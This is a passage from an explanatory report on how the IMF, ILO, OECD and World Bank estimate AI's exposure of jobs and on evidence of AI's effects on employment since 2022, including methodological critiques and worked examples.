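These are some of the worst cases. The first two forecasts were too optimistic, but economists could not have been expected to foresee a pandemic in January 2020. The other two were too pessimistic, although the IMF and the OECD made them after the pandemic had begun. A second wave did come, but governments paid firms to keep idle workers on their payrolls, and American employers rehired people much faster than after earlier recessions.

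A forecast can also seem correct because of an unrelated event. When the Forum published its first report in 2016, NDTV's *Robots, New Working Ways to Cost 5 Million Jobs by 2020* cited the report's figure alongside an ILO forecast that world unemployment would rise by 11 million by 2020. World unemployment had not risen by that much by 2019, but the pandemic then added three times that many people in a single year. Judged on 2020 alone, the ILO's forecast of a large increase would seem right, even though the pandemic caused the increase.

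### Longer forecasts about technology

The bureau's projection of American employment in 2024 was wrong by 9.4 million jobs, about four times the highest estimate of the jobs lost to Chinese imports. If a technology had as large an effect as those imports, it would be too small to detect by comparing projected and actual total employment. The accuracy of the total therefore doesn't show how well a forecaster estimated the technology's effect.

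Recessions also make job losses from technology hard to date, because American employers have made most of their cuts in routine jobs around recessions. Economists can rarely predict a recession a year ahead, so they have little chance of predicting the year in which a technology will displace most of the workers it threatens.

Long forecasts can avoid some of these problems. Recessions end, so an economist can predict that clerks will do worse than nurses over ten years without knowing when the next one will start. The bureau's results for office and production workers support this view, but those changes continued old trends. The bureau was much less successful with individual occupations and new kinds of work.

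The bureau projects that the United States will add 5.2 million jobs in 2024–34, down from 19.2 million in the previous decade. Baker's *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth* attributes the slowdown to lower immigration, not to AI. The bureau's error for 2024 was almost twice the total growth it now expects by 2034.

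## What the IMF, ILO, OECD and World Bank now say about AI

The best-known AI figures from the IMF, ILO, OECD and World Bank measure how many jobs are exposed to AI and do not estimate net job losses. Unlike most employer surveys and official projections, they have no target year. They range from 3.3% of the world's jobs to about 60% of jobs in rich countries, mainly because each institution counts something different.

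### How the IMF reached 40%

The IMF's earlier work on automation was mostly about pay. In the April 2017 *World Economic Outlook*, its economists attributed about half of the fall in workers' share of national income in advanced economies to technology. A year later, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an IMF working paper by Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, modelled an economy in which robots can easily take over people's work. In the model, output grows but inequality rises, and real wages fall, possibly for generations, before they recover. Neither study gave a forecast of job numbers that could be checked, because the first explained past changes and the second described a conditional scenario.

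In January 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI. The share was about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

Their starting point was an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. O\*NET, the American database that Frey and Osborne had used, rates how much each occupation relies on 52 human abilities. Felten, Raj and Seamans used crowdsourced ratings of how closely each ability was related to ten uses of AI. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition, according to Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. The ten ratings add up to the ability's own exposure, A. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over its abilities:

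Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Here L is how common the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is. Work that depends on understanding speech scores high, and work that depends on physical strength scores low.

Cazzaniga and colleagues called an occupation highly exposed if its score was above the median for all occupations, so about half of occupations are highly exposed by definition. The 40% figure is the share of the world's workers in that half. If AI became twice as capable at everything, the ranking of occupations would not change and the figure would still be 40%.

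The IMF's own economists had pointed out this limitation in October 2023, when Pizzinelli and four co-authors wrote that the index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers, and that trying to produce one would not be prudent yet. Three months later, all five were among the eight economists who published the 40% figure. The 2024 paper repeats that the scores are only relative, but its summary leaves this out.

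### The complementarity measure

The exposure index does not distinguish between jobs that AI might replace and jobs that it might improve, so Pizzinelli and colleagues built a second measure, of complementarity. They started with O\*NET's 57 "work contexts", which describe the physical and social conditions of each job, and chose 11 that they thought would make employers or the public reluctant to let AI work unsupervised. They then added a measure of training and grouped the results into six components.

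| Component | What raises an occupation's score |
|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for results and for other people's health |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors or physically close to others |
| Criticality | Serious consequences of errors, frequent and free decisions |
| Routine | Little existing automation, unstructured work |
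| Skills | Long education and training |

Each of the six components has a score of up to 100. Their average, divided by 100, is the occupation's complementarity, θ. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Cazzaniga and colleagues split the highly exposed occupations at that median.

| Share of jobs | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total exposed |
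|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

This is the basis for the IMF's statement that AI may harm about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries and could benefit the rest. In the six countries with detailed data, low-complementarity jobs were spread fairly evenly across income levels, while high-complementarity jobs were concentrated among well-paid workers.

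The measure's name overstates what it shows, because none of its six components records whether AI makes anyone more productive. Working outdoors raises the score because a machine that could replace an outdoor worker would be expensive. That might protect the job, but it doesn't mean AI will help with it. The measure comes closer to showing how well social habits and practical obstacles shield a job. Cazzaniga and colleagues use the word "shielding" and accept that the protection could weaken. For example, patients in countries with few doctors may welcome medical advice from AI.

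A shielded occupation can also shrink if its workers' productivity rises faster than demand, a possibility that Cazzaniga and colleagues mention in a footnote.

The boundaries between the groups are also unstable. Cazzaniga and colleagues gave surgeons as an example of high exposure with high complementarity, but the earlier paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues had put surgeons in the low-exposure group.

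### The same 40% in 2026

In January 2026, Kristalina Georgieva again put the share of jobs exposed to AI at nearly 40% in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (Georgieva, 2026). At the annual meetings in Bangkok that October, she called AI a "slow-moving tsunami". *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026) reported her warning that AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs over time.

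That is a fair description of exposure, since it covers good and bad outcomes. But the index does not measure speed, so it cannot support "slow-moving", and it cannot show that the change will be on the scale of a tsunami. AI had also improved enormously since Felten, Raj and Seamans built the index, and a figure based on a ranking could not reflect that improvement. The 40% does not draw on the IMF's newer evidence on hiring.

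### The ILO's grades of exposure

The ILO scores tasks instead of abilities. For its first index, in 2023, Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond had the language model GPT-4 rate how well such a model could do each task in the international list of occupations. They then classified occupations by the average and spread of their task scores. They classed an occupation as automatable if its average was high and its spread small, because AI could then do nearly all of its tasks. If the average was low and the spread wide, AI could do some tasks but not others, so they classed the occupation as one that AI could augment. They put 2.3% of the world's jobs in the first group and 13% in the second. Many occupations fitted neither group, and the ILO called these "the big unknown".

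The ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, replaced this index with a new one in 2025. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) describe the new index in *Disruption without Dividend*. The ILO and NASK began with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, which is far more detailed than the international list. They surveyed 1,640 workers about how far generative AI could automate such tasks, had experts check the answers, and used AI models to help score the full list. They then sorted occupations into six categories: not exposed, minimally exposed, and four grades of exposure. Occupations in grade 1 have a low average task score and a wide spread of scores, while those in grade 4 have the highest average and a narrow spread.

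According to the summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about 25% of workers are in one of the four grades of exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in grade 4, the highest. Grade 4 covers roughly 120 million jobs, most of them clerical. The exposed share ranges from 34% in high-income countries to 11% in low-income ones. The share in the top grade rose from 2.3% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2025, but the ILO changed the task list, the raters and the categories between the two estimates, so the rise does not measure AI's progress.

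### One clerk, two methods

The example below shows how the IMF and ILO methods differ when applied to a customer service clerk who answers questions by telephone. It follows the actual steps of each method but uses invented scores.

Under the IMF method, the clerk's occupation has exposure well above the median because the work depends mostly on understanding and producing language. Suppose its exposure is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that it scores 60 for communication, 40 for responsibility, 30 for physical conditions, 50 for criticality, 32 for routine and 40 for skills. The average is 42, so its complementarity, θ, is 0.42, which is below the median of 0.58. All clerks in the occupation therefore count as highly exposed with low complementarity.

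Pizzinelli and colleagues also combine the two scores into one that is meant to track the risk of replacement:

Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

For the clerk this is 0.80 × 0.89, or about 0.71. A lawyer with the same exposure but a θ of 0.70 would get 0.80 × 0.61, or about 0.49.

The ILO method starts with the clerk's tasks. Suppose there are five, and the raters give 0.7 to answering common questions, 0.7 to recording complaints, 0.6 to updating accounts, 0.6 to arranging refunds and 0.4 to calming angry callers. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is only 0.11, so the job would probably be in one of the top grades. If the scores were 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.27, and the job would be in a lower grade because a person would still have to do much of the work.

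Much of the gap between the IMF's total of 40% and the ILO's 25% comes from occupations nearer the middle of the exposure ranking, since both methods count telephone clerks as exposed. Suppose a country has 25 clerks, 25 teachers, 25 drivers and 25 farm labourers, ranked in that order for exposure. The IMF counts the top half of the list, so 50% of jobs are exposed. If the ILO's raters think AI can do few of a teacher's tasks well, only the clerks pass its threshold, and 25% of jobs are exposed. If AI becomes able to do many more teaching tasks and the raters score them again, the ILO's share rises to 50%, while the IMF's does not change.

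### The "GPTs are GPTs" scores

The most influential exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a March 2023 paper from outside the four institutions. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock wrote it as a team led from the AI company OpenAI. The title is a pun on generative pre-trained transformers, the technology behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

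"GPTs are GPTs" assessed whether access to a language model would at least halve the time workers needed for each task in O\*NET's lists for American occupations, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 each sorted the tasks into three groups: those for which a chatbot alone would be enough, those that would need extra software built on the model, and those for which neither would help.

The total depends heavily on how much weight the second group gets. Suppose a clerk has ten tasks. A chatbot alone would halve the time for two of them, and software connecting the model to the company's records would halve it for four more. The clerk's exposure is 20% if only the first group counts, 60% if both count fully, and 40% if each task in the second group counts as half, which is the weighting the team often used. For all American workers, they estimated that about 15% of tasks were exposed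 to a chatbot alone and between 47% and 56% once they included the software.

The OECD used these scores in its 2024 report on local job creation. It estimated that 26% of workers in its member countries were exposed, meaning that generative AI could halve the time needed for at least a fifth of their tasks. About 1% were highly exposed, with at least half of their tasks affected. The OECD said these shares could reach 70% and 39% as companies built AI into other software. Most of that increase comes from counting the second group of tasks as well as the first, rather than from a forecast of rapid change.

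An older OECD estimate that is still cited, from the 2023 *Employment Outlook*, put 27% of jobs in occupations at the highest risk of automation. These occupations used more than 25 skills and abilities that AI experts considered easy to automate. The OECD had gathered the experts' ratings before ChatGPT appeared, and the estimate covered robots and other machines as well as AI. The 27% is close to the 26% only by coincidence.

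Lund and colleagues trace how the 2023 scores have spread into studies for policymakers, often without the warnings that Eloundou's team attached. The scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023 with tasks from a list of American jobs. That list has no separate entry for data workers, who label AI training data, often in poorer countries. Researchers elsewhere must also match the American occupations to those in their own country. In a study of Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could use only occupations that matched cleanly.

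The tie to 2023 is a serious weakness because the technology has changed so much since then. Lund and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%.

Asking newer models the old questions leaves the matter unsettled. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yin and co-authors gave the original instructions to three current models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models rated the same tasks, so they differed in how they applied the test.

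The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes the test used by Eloundou's team as whether a language model can perform a task as well as a person in less than half the time, but the team had asked whether the model would help a person finish the task in half the time. A translation task might pass the original test and fail the World Bank's version if a translator has to correct the AI's first draft.

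The World Bank also compared the main exposure scores and found that they largely agree, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.90 between the Felten, Eloundou and ILO measures. This is reassuring about which occupations are more exposed than others, but it does not help establish how many jobs are exposed in total.

### The World Bank's 4.5%

The World Bank's latest estimates appear in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (August 2026), the press release for that year's *World Development Report*. The Bank estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries.

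In 2016 the World Bank said that machines could do two-thirds of the jobs in developing countries. The new figure is about nine-tenths lower, but the two figures measure different risks. The 2016 figure was an average probability that covered every kind of automation, including farm machinery and robots. The new one covers only generative AI, which can do little of the manual work that most people in poor countries do.

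The World Bank's exposure data come from Gmyrek and colleagues, who applied the ILO's 2025 index to 135 countries. They treat jobs in grades 3 and 4 as ones AI is more likely to automate, and jobs in grades 1 and 2 as ones it is more likely to improve. In high-income countries, about 17% of working women have jobs in grades 3 and 4, compared with 11% of men, largely because more women do clerical work.

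They also tested two assumptions that most global estimates share. The first is that workers can get online. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so only about 1% of all workers have both an exposed job and a connection. Clerks and other workers in the higher grades usually have internet access, even in poor countries. AI could therefore displace them quickly, while many of the shop assistants and drivers it might help cannot use it. The World Bank's 16.2% appears to include people without a connection.

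The second assumption is that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. This assumption also weakened the ILO's 2016 forecast for South-East Asia. Surveys of adult skills in 46 countries show that workers in poorer countries do much less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer ones. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the usual scores overstate exposure in poor countries.

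Unlike the other institutions, the World Bank included a date in some of its work on exposure to AI. If 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed by 2035. If AI spreads to manual work and the rate is 10%, the share will exceed 50%. These are scenarios, not forecasts, because the World Bank's economists chose both rates, and they cover exposure, not employment. A separate World Bank model of Poland does cover employment, and its results depend on how easily workers can move from automated tasks to new ones.

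### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Share of jobs | What it counts | Data | AI assumed | Horizon | Net job loss claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | Almost 40% worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | Jobs in occupations above the median for exposure | US ability ratings, employment in 142 countries | Ten uses of AI, from a 2021 index | None | No |
| ILO, 2025 | 25%, with 3.3% in the top grade | Jobs in occupations whose tasks generative AI could partly or mostly do | Polish task list, worker survey, experts, AI models | Generative AI in about 2025 | None | No |
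| OECD, 2023 | 27% of jobs in member countries | Jobs that use many easily automated skills | Expert ratings of about 100 skills and abilities | All automation technology before ChatGPT | None | No |
| OECD, 2024 | 26% of workers in member countries | Workers for whom AI could halve the time on a fifth of tasks | "GPTs are GPTs" scores | Language models of early 2023 | None | No |
| World Bank, 2026 | 4.5% in developing countries, 14.2% in rich ones | Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | ILO index, surveys and employment data | Generative AI in about 2025 | None (separate scenarios to 2035) | No |

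The institutions agree that AI exposes more jobs in rich countries than in poor ones, and that clerical work is among the most vulnerable. They disagree about whether the exposed jobs are at greater risk in poor countries or in rich ones. The IMF estimates that 69% of exposed jobs in low-income countries have low complementarity, meaning AI is less likely to assist the people doing them, compared with 55% in advanced economies. The World Bank estimates that 43% of exposed jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 22% in other countries.

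A likely reason for the reversal is how the methods classify common jobs such as selling goods in a shop. The IMF method tends to give a shop assistant low complementarity, because the job needs little training and mistakes are rarely serious. The ILO index puts many sales jobs in the lower grades, where AI can do some of the tasks and a person does the rest. The two groups of poorer countries also differ, but that cannot explain a reversal. A finance minister in a low-income country could read one institution's estimate that AI threatens to replace workers in 18% of jobs, and another's that the share across developing countries is 4.5%. Neither institution has explained the difference.

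## AI exposure scores and employment since 2022

Economists can use exposure scores to test whether exposed occupations have done worse than others since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although the scores do not forecast job losses. In the United States, total employment in exposed occupations has held up, but the number of young people working in them has fallen. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. The results of these tests depend partly on which exposure ranking the researchers use.

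### How far the scores agree

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) ran the "GPTs are GPTs" test with three newer AI models. Average exposure varied 3.6-fold between the models, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. The share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, published by IZA World of Labor. Accountants, for example, were highly exposed in Claude 4.5's ratings but much less exposed in Gemini 2.5's, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

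The estimated effect on jobs also depended on which model rated exposure. When Yin and colleagues compared American counties, they found a statistically significant negative effect with one model's ratings and a positive effect too small to distinguish from chance with another's.

Rankings of occupations by AI exposure are more consistent than estimates of the share of jobs exposed. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. But the correlations between the models' rankings were all between 0.74 and 0.92. The claim that clerks are more exposed than cleaners is therefore much safer than the claim that 38% of jobs are exposed.

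Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the 2023 test, which Henseke and colleagues adapted. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different test with three recent models, and the models' average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1.

The totals also depend on the weight given to tasks that need extra software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built a new index and compared it with the 2023 scores. They counted fewer exposed workers with their index than with the 2023 scores when they gave such tasks the usual weight of a half, but more when they gave them no weight. They regard the weight as a choice that data cannot settle.

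Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Frank and co-authors compared a decade of exposure measures and found weak, and sometimes negative, correlations between them. The World Bank's correlations were much higher, but they covered only three recent AI measures. Frank's study also included the Oxford scores of 2013, which rated low-paid work as most at risk, whereas newer scores give office work the highest ratings.

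Frank and co-authors found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. This is a large improvement, but a combination weighted towards the most informative scores should beat each one alone. The unemployment records cover only 2010 to 2020, so they cannot show whether the scores predict the effects of chatbots.

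Even a stable ranking of occupations may measure something other than exposure to AI. Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* found that the Felten and "GPTs are GPTs" scores largely reflect how much mental work an occupation involves. If employment in desk jobs falls for any reason, a test using these scores will show a fall in "AI-exposed" jobs.

### Fewer young workers in exposed American jobs

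The best-known evidence of a decline comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using the "GPTs are GPTs" scores.

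Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

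Employers made this change mostly by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, a drop at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the effect, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Base pay did not diverge as employment did.

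The study also used data from Anthropic on what people ask its model Claude to do. Some users hand over a whole task, while others work through it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly worked with the model. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself affected employment, because a general slump in office hiring should not depend on how people use AI. However, the usage data cover only one AI company's customers, and the pattern for collaborative use is less clear in newer data.

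The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations compared with the American economy, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Job titles were missing for about 30% of workers, and the researchers could fill in only some of these titles from the same workers' other records. National surveys show a smaller gap between exposed and other young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

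Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar decline in the US government's monthly household survey, using data through June 2026. They split American job tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces and had three AI models rate each piece at four stages of the technology, from before chatbots to AI agents, rather than relying on a fixed score from 2023. They then compared the rise in each occupation's score with the change in its employment between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026.

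The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each additional 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure score, on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which again suggests that fewer were entering them. The number of college graduates aged 30 to 49 in full-time jobs grew. None of these patterns appeared in the same comparison for 2017 to 2022.

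Most of the decline was among young people without a degree, in office work and especially customer service. Programming and other technical jobs contributed little, although they had received most of the public attention. The ILO and the other institutions had ranked clerical work among the most exposed occupations, so this result supports their choice of occupation. But American firms may also have moved customer service jobs abroad, and call centres in the Philippines were still adding workers in 2025.

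Dominski and colleagues estimate that total employment in exposed occupations fell by about 2%, but the survey is too small to distinguish this from no change. An 8% fall in the number of workers under 30, who hold about a quarter of the jobs, would reduce the total by about the same amount.

In the 2025 version of their paper, which Lund and colleagues summarise, Dominski and Lee reported that exposed occupations had lost employment overall and had higher unemployment. In the new version, which uses different scores and more than a year of extra data, they find neither. The result for young workers is more secure because the payroll records, an independent source, also show it.

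### The IMF's regional estimate

The IMF's January 2026 note, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured demand for AI skills in online job advertisements across American local labour markets and tracked employment for five years after those skills first appeared in each area. It reported employment losses in the occupations the IMF considers most vulnerable, those with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it.

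Where demand for AI skills was one percentage point higher, employment in the vulnerable occupations was 6.3% lower after five years. Demand had risen by 0.57 percentage points, which gives the 3.6% that the IMF published (6.3 × 0.57). Total employment in these areas showed no gain.

The five-year estimate is mainly about earlier kinds of AI, such as software that sorts data or predicts sales, and not about chatbots. For five years to have passed by January 2026, the skills must have appeared by early 2021, well before ChatGPT. Employment in low-exposure occupations was also 4% to 5% lower in the first and third years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in exposed jobs may have spread to other local businesses, but these areas may also have been doing worse for unrelated reasons.

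The note also cites French research in which firms that adopted AI hired more people. The French and American results can both be right, because an adopting firm may grow by taking customers from rivals that then cut staff. Evans made the same point about microelectronics in 1985. The rivals' job losses can appear in a regional comparison but not in a study of adopting firms.

At the Bangkok meetings in October 2026, IMF economist Divya Kirti cited research that hiring demand had fallen by about 10% in jobs where AI is more useful, according to Liu. This is the IMF's newest figure, and it is harder to assess because Liu's article does not name the study, the country or the period. Kirti added that employers still wanted people in these jobs, but ones who could use AI to do more.

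A 10% fall in hiring is much smaller than a 10% fall in employment. Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 workers leave each year and are normally replaced. If the firm hires 10% fewer people, it takes on 180 and ends the year with 980 workers, a fall of 2%.

### Studies that found little effect or the reverse

In an early study of actual AI use in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either up to 2024. Any effects were smaller than 1%, according to a summary by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

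This study has an advantage over the American ones because it compares people and workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not, instead of relying on a score. But it ended before AI agents were common, and a survey of workers can miss beginners who were never hired. Three newer studies help fill that gap. According to Dominski and colleagues, they used administrative data from Nordic countries and found little effect on young workers.

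Henseke and colleagues found that the exposure of the average job in Britain rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost entirely because more people worked in exposed occupations. Displacement from those occupations would have lowered the average. But the 2023–24 survey began less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and Britain had been gaining professional jobs and losing manual ones for decades. The result is therefore stronger evidence that exposure scores identify growing professions than that AI has not harmed employment.

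They also found that exposed occupations lost some of their pay advantage. The pay gap between an occupation a quarter of the way down the exposure ranking and one three-quarters of the way down narrowed by about 2%. The result held for all nine AI raters, but the decline had begun before ChatGPT was released.

Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, applied the ILO's exposure scores to nine broad occupational groups across Europe. Employment grew faster in the more exposed groups in both periods compared, although growth picked up most in the least exposed third.

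The researchers also examined an OECD index that tracks hiring of people with AI skills relative to all hiring. Between 2019 and 2024, a country's employment tended to grow more slowly when the index was higher. This doesn't necessarily show that AI displaced workers, because the index can rise without any growth in AI hiring. If a country hires 100 AI specialists every year while total hiring falls from 10,000 to 8,000, the specialists' share rises from 1% to 1.25%. Employment growth would slow in the same year because total hiring fell, not because of AI. Two or three countries also accounted for most of the relationship, and in a newer set of data it disappeared when the researchers left out 2021, when European statisticians changed their survey.

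A newer score tries to measure what AI agents can do on their own. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, scored 236 American occupations in five regions with large technology industries. They multiplied four numbers for each task and added up the results:

Score = Σ (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

Workflow coverage is high if an AI agent could finish the task without handing it to a person. Adoption depends on how quickly Gupta and Kumar expect firms in the region to install agents. Credit analysts and judges tied for the highest scores. Gupta and Kumar accept that the law protects judges' jobs, but the score does not account for this.

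Across 296 combinations of occupation and region, the correlation between the score and job growth from May 2023 to May 2024 was −0.04, so the score did not indicate which jobs grew. Gupta and Kumar argue that AI agents had not yet spread widely enough to affect employment. Any forecaster whose predicted job losses have not occurred could give a similar explanation, but Gupta and Kumar also made a testable prediction. They expected the correlation to fall below −0.15 in the figures for May 2024 to May 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics was due to publish in May 2026, and promised to report the result either way.

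Few people who publish exposure scores have made such a clear prediction, and anyone can now compare it with the official figures. The prediction is so easy to meet that a failure would be more informative than a success. A success would not prove much, because a correlation of −0.15 means that the score accounts for only about 2% of the differences in job growth, and higher interest rates could produce a relationship that weak.

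### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates. Rates rose from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, particularly technology companies whose profits lie years ahead. These companies had also hired heavily when the pandemic moved work and shopping online, and they began to cut back in late 2022. A firm that stops expanding can keep its experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, so either cause could reduce employment among young workers even if AI had no effect.

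The timing partly supports these explanations. Dominski and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Frank and co-authors, which found that the market for exposed jobs began to weaken in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible causes by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows the gap in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It covers firms in the ADP records since 2018.

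| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring during the pandemic is also a poor explanation. Exposed occupations gained relative to others in that period, but by November 2022 they had already returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so if employers had only been correcting their over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there. The pattern also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

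Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in early-career hiring. Most exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person. Henseke and colleagues cite a study by Lambert and Schindler which found that the scope for remote work, not AI, accounted for the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure from the same study and found that it explained only a small part of the gap they had observed. Dominski and colleagues found that their estimate shrank by up to half when they controlled for both the level of remote work in each occupation and changes in that level.

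Scores from all nine of Henseke's raters showed British job advertisements for AI-exposed occupations falling after 2022 relative to those for other occupations. Once the researchers allowed for which jobs people could do from home, scores from seven raters showed a relative rise, and scores from the other two showed a small relative fall.

Adjusting for education changes the results from the American payroll data the most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But language models are especially good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. If AI is the reason graduates are struggling, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure.

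Other evidence suggests that a weak graduate market is not the whole explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and in the household survey the decline was mainly among young people without a degree. Dominski and colleagues also cite Fairlie and Wu, who found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates up to the summer of 2026.

### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

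AI has probably contributed to the fall in the number of young Americans in jobs exposed to it. The decline appears in both payroll records and a national survey, has grown as AI has improved, and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to take over tasks. If interest rates and pandemic over-hiring were the cause, the decline would be expected to fade after 2023.

AI's contribution is much less certain. With all three controls, the margin of error in the payroll data runs from a gap of zero to one of 19 percentage points. The Nordic results are also hard to reconcile with a large effect, because employers there can buy the same AI models. Stronger job protection is unlikely to explain the difference, since it usually makes employers more cautious about hiring beginners. But Nordic firms may have been slower to reorganise their work around AI.

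Evidence of a wider loss of employment is weak. The British and European studies found that exposed occupations were still growing, and the American ones found no significant overall decline. The IMF's 3.6% is the main estimate of a loss across all ages, but it applies only to certain occupations and mostly reflects older technology.

Fewer than 100 of every 1,000 workers in the ADP payroll sample are aged 22 to 25, and in November 2022 about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which is at most 57 people. Growth of 10% would have raised that number to about 63, but it fell by 11%, to about 51. Even if AI caused the entire difference, that is at most about 12 fewer jobs per 1,000, whereas the IMF classifies about 600 of every 1,000 jobs in advanced economies as exposed.

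## Why exposed jobs are often not lost

Far fewer jobs have been lost to AI so far than are exposed to it, though the gap may narrow as more employers adopt the technology. But earlier technologies left a wide gap too, because a machine's ability to do a worker's tasks is not enough to eliminate the job. The machine also has to cost less than the worker and save enough labour that the firm could do the same amount of work with fewer people. Even then, lower prices may bring in so many customers that the firm still needs all its workers.

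### Whether the machine pays for itself

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated these costs for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in American job descriptions that such a system might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a replacement would have to be. Then they estimated the cost of building the system and running it for five years, and compared that with the pay of the workers who do the task now.

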